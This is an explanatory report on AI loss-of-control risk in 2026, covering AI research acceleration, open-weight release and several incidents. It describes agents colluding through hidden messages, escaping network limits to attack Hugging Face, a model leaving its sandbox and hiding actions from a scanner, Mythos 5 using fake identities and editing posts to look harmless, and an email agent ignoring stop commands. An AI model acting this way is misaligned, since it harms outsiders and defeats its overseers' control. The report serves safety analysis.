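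METR (2026) reviewed that assessment and agreed with the rating, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the rating mainly because later tests, and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field, suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, because research could accelerate dangerously while people still did part of it, especially if evaluation did not keep pace.

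According to ai.rud.is, by August Anthropic still rated the risk "low" but was less confident, because models scored too well on its best task-based tests for those tests to show further improvement. February's table had said "very low", but Anthropic had also summarised all its February ratings as "low", so it is unclear whether the rating itself changed.

Anthropic also believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested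 that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Although METR accepted that the risk was low, it thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Whether research is speeding up

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and reviewed private data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

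Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which are based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
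| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) also notes that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely, so people who saw only released models could have missed it.

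METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was also dropped midway through the project. That check could have helped show whether safety research was keeping up.

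*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

A model's capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If compute had contributed only half as much as methods, doubling the total would require methods to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

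Finding better methods also takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour:

labour speed-up needed = (speed-up in methods)²

For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers must therefore work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as the easier ones are used up. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but people often misjudge their own productivity.

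Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much faster staff must work for progress to double. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for suggesting that doubling would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood guesses that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. If Redwood is right, a fourfold gain leaves almost no safety margin before progress doubles, rather than the wide margin Anthropic's estimate implies.

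Under Anthropic's policy, "dramatic acceleration" occurs when overall progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, the company said it might be about to reach this threshold. Cotra believes it already has. That is plausible, but METR's main estimate is slightly less than twofold and covers only well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns overall capabilities.

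The evidence about Google DeepMind is more limited. In an interview published in late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug later models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, which Anthropic says it has not achieved. Google's AI could therefore fit the article's definition while people still direct the work.

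A remark in an interview is also weaker evidence of a speed-up than METR's review of Anthropic's private data. METR's finding concerns only Anthropic. It is good reason to think that research there has accelerated, but not to assume the same of every frontier developer.

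## Why release may add loss-of-control risk of its own

Ordinary customers do not train frontier models, so they cannot start a misalignment cycle. But once a developer releases a model, many more copies of it run, often on tasks the developer never tested. Some customers will connect it to essential bank or hospital systems. If the release includes the weights, copies can also run where the developer cannot monitor them.

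Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that loss of control requires a model that can undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. Training largely determines a model's abilities and tendencies, but whoever deploys it chooses the environment. They write that the likelihood and severity of loss of control "depend heavily" on where and how people deploy a system. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's view that the probability may be similar everywhere.

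### Criticality, access and permissions

Bengio and colleagues describe a model's environment by three factors. Criticality is the importance of the systems the model interacts with, such as energy grids or financial systems. Access is the resources and channels through which the model can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions it is authorised to take, such as running code or making payments.

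The table applies these factors to three typical agents. The entries are illustrative, because real agents of each kind vary widely.

| | Coding agent inside an AI lab | Consumer agent | Agent in a government office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | High: training code, safeguards, later models | Low for each user | High if many people depend on its decisions |
| Access | Private code, large computing clusters | One person's email and payment accounts, the web | Case files, official databases |
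| Permissions | Run code, start experiments and other agents | Send and delete messages, spend money | Recommend or make official decisions |
| Copies | Tens of thousands | Possibly millions | From one to thousands |
| Who can stop it | Specialist staff who control the servers | The user, on noticing a problem | Officials, perhaps with a supplier's help |

The lab agent has the broadest access, so the comparison supports Anthropic's view that a single agent is usually most dangerous inside a developer. But the government agent could affect systems that are just as critical, and it might need less skill to do harm. It could wrongly cut off people's benefits using the office's own authority, whereas an agent misdirecting a lab's research would have to deceive experts.

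One consumer agent can do little damage, but millions of copies of the same model may share a fault. Suppose three million people each let an agent spend up to $500 without asking, and a change to a popular website triggers the same error in every agent on the same day. The agents could together misspend up to $1.5 billion, slightly above the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues set between deviation and bounded loss of control. Banks could probably reverse many of the payments, and the developer of a closed model could suspend it, so people would probably regain control quickly. If the agents failed at different times, someone would probably fix the error after the first few cases. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers worry about such correlated failures, but that there is little empirical evidence about them so far.

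Customers also choose an agent's access and permissions themselves. Bengio and colleagues expect deployers to face pressure to cut back on limits that are costly or slow to set up. AI companies face this pressure too, but they employ people who study the risks, and a small business that installs an agent probably does not.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, gave a consumer agent called OpenClaw access to her email. OpenClaw is open-source software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks. Its website says it clears inboxes, sends emails, manages calendars and checks users in for flights (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Yue had first tried it on a small "toy" inbox and told it to check with her before acting. When she let it work on her full inbox, it started deleting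 messages without asking.

The size of the inbox seems to have caused the problem. An agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session it replaces older text with a shorter version, a process called compaction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to its host computer, a Mac mini, and ended it there. The AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds were deleted.

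This was a deviation as Stix and colleagues define it, though a minor one. The agent harmed one person's email, and she stopped it by reaching the computer. None of these accounts suggests that it tried to stop her or to keep running elsewhere. A lost instruction is enough to explain what it did, without any hidden aim.

The way control failed could still matter in a more serious case. Yue's test on a small inbox did not predict what the agent would do with a large one, a small example of Meta's scenario in which test performance fails to predict behaviour in use. Her commands to stop also had no effect, so she had to shut the agent down another way, which she could do because the computer was nearby. A customer whose agent runs on a rented server might have to find the right account settings or contact the provider. Developers are not always quick either. The OpenAI run continued for two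 and a half hours after a person began reviewing it. But developers control the servers on which their agents run.

### No central monitor and no recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor or withdraw it, as the UK government's AI Security Institute points out in its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

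Some writers on AI safety argued in 2025 that nobody had a plan for losing control of an open-weight model. Most research on controlling AI assumes that the organisation running a model wants to keep control and takes at least basic precautions. That may be true of a frontier developer but is unlikely to be true of everyone who downloads a model. In April 2023 an anonymous developer gave an early agent, ChaosGPT, the goals of destroying humanity and attaining immortality. The agent was far too weak to do serious damage, but someone might try the same with a stronger model.

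Bengio and colleagues also consider people who might deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. Others who are emotionally attached to an AI system might remove its restrictions for ethical reasons. Nobody knows how common these motives are. Such cases fall between misuse and loss of control, because a person starts them but the system could end up with nobody directing it.

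An agent built on an open model could also run independently more easily, because it could download another copy of the weights. It would still need computers and money. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI compared the cost of simulated cyberattacks that used 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far in the attack. Lower costs help legitimate users, but they would also let an AI agent with little money keep more copies of itself running.

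Even without a central monitor, each copy of a released model runs on somebody's computer, and that person can usually switch it off. Loss of control would require a copy that its operator could not or would not stop, and that cloud companies, the authorities and other AI systems could not stop either. The ability to recall a model would matter most if researchers found a dangerous tendency in every copy, because without recall, thousands of separate operators would have to act.

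A ban on publishing the most capable weights would be hard to enforce. It would have to apply worldwide, since people anywhere can download a model published in one country. Someone could also leak the weights of a closed model, and finding private copies might require intrusive surveillance. AISI thinks that several measures in training, safeguarding, auditing and access could reduce the risks of open-weight models, especially in combination, but that none guarantees safety. There is still no good plan for regaining control of an open model after its release.

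### Whether stronger closed models give enough warning

A common reply is that dangerous behaviour will appear first in the stronger models inside AI companies. The companies could then warn everyone else, giving people time to strengthen their defences or stop the release of similar open models. Stronger models that remain under control could also help contain a weaker one that people had lost control of. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, gives this reply some support. In July, the testers found that Kimi K3, a new model whose developer was about to publish the weights, performed significantly below the latest frontier models in cybersecurity.

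How much time people would have depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Researchers usually estimate this by finding when closed models first reached the scores that open models have now. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses its own benchmarks. Mozilla, which favours open-source software, estimates the lag in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (AISI and Barry) covers only cybersecurity.

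| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026, GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
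| Raschka, December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

The estimates show no clear trend. AISI's figure for cybersecurity has fallen, but Epoch AI's general figure rose from about three months in October 2025 to four by May 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*. More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on new simulated networks and concluded that the gap had broadly held. Kimi's weights became public in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out. The US Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) suggested that the gap might instead be widening, because American companies use AI to speed up development of their next models.

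The estimated lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months on public ones, possibly because developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests. If so, the longer estimates are a better guide to how these models handle unfamiliar work. None of the figures in the table directly measures the abilities most relevant to loss of control, such as evading monitors or surviving independently.

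The estimates also leave out the time a developer uses a model before announcing it. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it in April. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported for Anthropic that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete cyberattacks autonomously. People outside Anthropic therefore had less than six months from the announcement to prepare, while Anthropic had about seven months from the start of internal use.

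That time was useful for cybersecurity. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The defenders knew what kind of danger was coming and could start fixing programs. People warned about loss of control might not have such a clear task.

A developer also has to notice the danger and report it before anyone else can respond. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its cybersecurity incident from January, as long as the whole lag in many of these estimates. Developers might also disagree about whether a worrying test result is serious enough to report, since they have no common standard. Even after a warning, governments might have no process for stopping an open release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White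 House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models did not cover open models.

The reply also depends on the strongest models becoming dangerous first. They may plausibly be the first to have dangerous abilities, but Bengio and colleagues' account also includes tendencies and opportunity. A less capable open model with worse safety training could cause harm first if someone gave it control of a critical system. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 violating instructions in some of its tests. Closed models do this too, so the result does not show that open models behave worse, but it is a reason not to assume that a weaker model will be safe until a stronger one has misbehaved.

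### Gradual dependence

Broad adoption of AI could also undermine human control if people rely on it too much for decisions or other important functions of society, even if no agent escapes or resists them. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. Their main analysis covers only active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight.

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a day, and a trained official needs half an hour to decide one. Each official can decide 16 in an eight-hour day, so the office needs 625 officials. It brings in an agent that recommends decisions, and officials find that they rarely disagree with it. Over several years the office reduces its staff to 25, who can thoroughly check 400 applications a day, or 4% of the total. They can still override any decision they review, but most decisions now go through without an official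 seeing them.

If the office then finds a serious fault, switching off the agent would leave 9,600 applications undecided every day. Officials might keep using it because the delays would harm more people than the fault. They would still be technically able to shut it down, but much less able to do so in practice.

A single office that came to depend on AI could recover by hiring experienced officials from elsewhere. If every office depended on AI, few people would still know how to do the work, and training replacements could take years. An AI company can become dependent on its own agents, but society as a whole loses control in this way only if many institutions adopt AI, which usually requires release.

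Dependence also makes a closed release harder to reverse. If hospitals and government offices cannot work without a model, withdrawing it is much less useful as a safety measure. Customers can keep using an open-weight model after its developer withdraws it from sale, which avoids one form of dependence, but a government office would still need people who could do its work if it had to stop using the model.

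Heavy use of AI is not by itself loss of control, since people already depend on electricity and banking software without having lost control of them. It becomes loss of control if people can no longer judge what the AI decides or feasibly replace it. Under Meta's definition, a transition that took five years and did a lot of damage might still count as feasible recovery, which would make the benefits office a case of severe dependence rather than loss of control. Offices can reduce the danger by keeping enough trained staff and regularly practising work without the agent, though this uses up some of the savings that led them to adopt it.

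### What outsiders can find

Release also gives more people a chance to find faults. Bengio and colleagues note that some problems appear only in real use, so tests before deployment can miss them. Customers give a model tasks and data that its developer would not think of, and may notice when it does something they did not want. Yue's post about her inbox received nearly 10 million views, so many people learned of the danger from one minor accident. Users are much less likely to notice sabotage that a model hides well, and many will not report the faults they do see.

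Developers can use what they learn from customers to reassess a model. Meta plans to include evidence from earlier deployments in its preparedness reports and to update a report if a model is involved in a major incident. It also argues that an open release lets the wider community inspect and assess a model independently.

Outside researchers at CAISI, AISI, Irregular and Anthropic have tested open models from Chinese companies. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, but that the model might resist jailbreaks and attempts to hijack its agents better than other Chinese open models. Researchers with the weights can also study a model's internal workings, which is usually impossible through a customer interface. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work requires access to the weights. Because the developer cannot change or withdraw a downloaded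 copy, other researchers can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later.

That permanence means the developer cannot correct the copies people already have if researchers find something dangerous. Closed release allows less inspection, but outsiders can still test the model's behaviour without negotiating access with the company. When only staff use a model, outsiders cannot scrutinise it unless the developer arranges it, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did with METR.

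## What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, models that a company or government institute was running for its own purposes attacked, or tried to attack, people and organisations that had no part in the work. These cases are evidence about whether a model can harm outsiders before it is released. Most arose in capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers ask a model to break into a fictional computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Developers use these exercises to find out how much a model could help a hacker and which safeguards it needs before release. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that customers would face so that they can measure everything the model can do.

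| Case | Who ran the model | Released at the time? | Safeguards missing | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Main model never meant for release; GPT-5.6 Sol already released | Filters against hacking, customer-product instructions, monitoring of the models' reasoning | Hugging Face stopped it on its own servers; OpenAI stopped the runs after a security alert |
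| Long-running model, disclosed in July | OpenAI | No | Monitoring of whole sequences of actions | OpenAI suspended staff access |
| Four Anthropic cases, from January | Anthropic, with the testing firm Irregular | No | Filters against hacking, live monitoring | One model stopped itself; Anthropic found the cases later |
| Muse Spark 1.1, disclosed in August | Meta, with Irregular | Public by the time of disclosure | Some standard safeguards | Unclear |
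| Claude Mythos 5, July | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | To invited users only | Filters against hacking | AISI stopped all runs within an hour of an alert |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks, on machines the company had cut off from the open internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got past those controls. They were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages and began dividing up the work. Some looked for solutions on outside services. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal systems.

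A research model used only inside OpenAI carried out most of the attack. In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the model a prototype that was never intended for public release. Withholding the model from public release would therefore not have protected Hugging Face. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. They spent days attacking a real company, and this did not improve their scores.

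This explanation does not require the agents to have had a hidden long-term aim, but they did not stick entirely to their tasks. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own problems and instead gained access and gathered information for the group. One agent recognised that an attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

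Staff had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the affected system without realising what the messages meant. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents started running code on Hugging Face's servers. By then the agents also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

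OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not in this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. So the evaluation had weaker protection than much of the company's everyday internal work, even though the models' task was more dangerous.

### The models that OpenAI suspended

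The case closest to ordinary internal use involved a different OpenAI model, designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in May. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using the model under monitoring saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests before deployment had missed.

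In one example, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the instructions for its benchmark asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but the incident shows that a company cannot take back information once an agent has published it. In another example, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and disguised its actions from a security scanner, though it openly told the user what it was doing.

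OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions for longer and added a monitor that could assess a whole sequence of actions and pause a session. Staff had regained limited access several weeks before OpenAI published this account on 20 July, and there had been no serious circumvention of the new safeguards in that time. The next day, the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack and said it had deliberately left these safeguards off in that evaluation.

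During internal use, close monitoring of a small group of users revealed the problem and allowed OpenAI to correct it with little harm. But a company can have good safeguards in one part of its internal work and none in another, so readers can learn little about the riskiest setting from a description of the best-protected one.

OpenAI later suspended a much larger part of its work. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, as it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). This was separate from its August pause of some reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The September incident involved a model still in research, so it arose before any decision about release, as did the attack on Hugging Face.

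### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases among 141,006 test runs, and the company found a fourth in August. Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for hacking ability, had built all four test environments. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

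- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, downloaded user data and deleted some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry for the programming language Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it during the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to enter that company's database.
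- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the application was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task.

The models had gone through safety training, unlike the helpful-only versions that companies sometimes use in tests. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of the first cases.

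Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta did not name the model, but the news site The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (OECD, 2026) adds that the model altered the other company's systems.

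Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) treated the case as a risk of using "pre-release models internally". But she also asked Meta for a dated timeline, so it was apparently not yet public whether the attack came before or after the release. She asked how Meta had detected and contained the attack as well.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

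The AISI case differs from the others because a government institute, not the developer, was running the models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in late July. AISI gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that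 avoiding it depended on people being careful.

The agents already had internet access, so none of them tried to break out of AISI's isolated machines. Three days after the activity began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system, but the institute had no dedicated monitoring of the evaluation as it ran.

Mythos 5 was not generally available. Anthropic offers it only to invited organisations for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

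### Whether the tests or the models were at fault

At first Anthropic thought its cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they followed an instruction to attack. Such exercises often use realistic targets, so a model could reasonably mistake a real company for a fictional one.

By September, Anthropic had partly changed its view. It had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the original test, varying the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect on the attacks, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and was reckless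 about possible harm.

The experiments also weakened a more hopeful conclusion from July, when Anthropic pointed out that its newest model, the internal research model, was the only one to stop on its own. When Anthropic reran that model, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7's results were more encouraging, because it attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

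AISI's investigators reached similar conclusions in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the investigators saw similar results in other companies' models.

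A faulty network setting was necessary for the Anthropic and Meta attacks, but it does not explain all the incidents. OpenAI's agents got past restrictions on their internet access. AISI had provided access on purpose, and most of its runs stayed within the task. In each case the model also had to choose to act against a third party, or at least ignore signs that it was doing so.

But these tasks were unusual, because nearly all the models had been told to hack something, often with no intended solution that they could reach. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where users aren't asking for a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is still a high rate, and a simulation may not predict what the models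 would do on real systems.

It seems unlikely that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected this. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it before OpenAI admitted involvement, and AISI has no product to sell.

### Whether the incidents count as loss of control

Pistillo and colleagues describe 2026 as the year of the first real bounded loss-of-control incidents, "all originating in internal deployment" and involving all the leading AI companies. Their sources cover the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta attacks and a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Both parts of this description depend on contested definitions.

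Under Meta's definition, the incidents in the table were not loss of control, because people regained control or the activity ended. They would be deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues built in 2025, since nothing in the published accounts suggests damage near the lower boundary for bounded cases. Pistillo and colleagues can call the incidents bounded because they consider what an event *could* do to homeland security. The attack on Hugging Face fits that criterion best, since the attacking agents obtained credentials in four regions and used previously unknown weaknesses. Calling an incident bounded is harder to defend when a model stole a few hundred database rows with basic techniques.

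The Hugging Face case also comes closest to loss of control because OpenAI did not know for more than a week that its agents were attacking another company. The agents had also regained internet access soon after staff repaired the system they had used to get it before. However, there is no sign that they could have resisted a shutdown. OpenAI could end the runs once it understood what was happening, so the failure was mainly one of monitoring.

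It is also debatable whether the cases arose in internal deployment. Meta's definitions count pre-deployment evaluation as development, so Anthropic's four cases and most of the Hugging Face attack would fall under development. The cases involving GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a long-running model that staff were using for research would fit less clearly. AISI's test was external unless outside testers count as privileged users of an internal system, as they do in *AI Behind Closed Doors* by Stix and colleagues. Pistillo and colleagues do not cite AISI's report as a source for the incidents.

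How a test or incident is classified affects which rules apply and what needs fixing. If a test counts as development, a safety rule that takes effect at deployment does not cover it, even when the model has tools and an open connection. If the incidents were accidents caused by badly configured networks, the remedy is better isolation and closer checks on testing firms. If they were alignment failures, developers also need to change how they train the models, because customers may later receive a model with the same tendencies.

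The label also affects the argument about internal use and release. If the incidents count as internal deployment, they are evidence for the view of Apollo Research and Anthropic that the greatest danger lies inside developers, but if they count as tests, they are evidence mainly about testing. Meta's claim compares types of deployment, so under Meta's definitions most of these cases would not be evidence for or against it.

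AISI offers a more useful description, warning of harm from capable agents in an "internal research or privileged-access setting". The hacking tests all involved a capable model, a demanding goal and fewer safeguards than usual. These conditions are probably more common inside developers, but AISI created them outside one, and a customer could do the same.

Companies run hacking tests largely to decide which safeguards a model needs before outsiders can use it, so some of these attacks on outsiders, though classed as internal incidents, were a side effect of preparing for release. A developer that planned to keep a model private might run fewer such tests, but it would then know less about what the model could do to its own systems.

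### Why the cases do not give comparable rates

The attack on Hugging Face is enough to show that a model can harm outsiders without being released. The incidents do not show how likely such harm is, or whether it is more likely than harm from a released model.

The rates vary enormously even within testing. In Anthropic's first review, models broke into real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of 43 runs, a rate roughly 5,000 times as high. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. Much of the difference between Anthropic's and AISI's results probably comes from the tasks and the models. AISI used one hard exercise with internet access, while Anthropic searched many kinds of tests, most of which may never have reached a real system.

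Safeguards also make a large difference. OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise its surroundings while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. The attacks in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would attack anyone in normal customer use.

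A lower attack rate among customers would not settle the comparison, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer runs one million hacking tests without safeguards, and one in 10,000 leads to an attack on an outsider. Customers have one billion sessions, and safeguards reduce the rate on similar tasks to one in a million. The number of attacks from customers' sessions then depends on how many of those sessions resemble a hacking test.

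| | Similar tasks | Attacks per task | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests, no safeguards | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Customers, one session in 10,000 is similar | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 |
| Customers, one session in ten is similar | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

The developer's tests are a hundred times as dangerous per task in both comparisons, but they account for nearly all the expected attacks in one and half in the other.

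The number of incidents also depends on what people count. They usually count the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, although many agents took part. Anthropic's four incidents cover seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company four times. AISI's single incident covers ten runs and 19 actions. Some cases also share a cause. Irregular built the environments in all four Anthropic cases and was responsible for the misconfiguration that Meta blamed for its incident, so these five cases are not independent evidence of how often internal tests go wrong.

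The disclosure dates also do not show that models became more dangerous in July. Anthropic's cases go back to January, and the company found them because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. More searching would produce a cluster of reports even if the rate of incidents had not changed.

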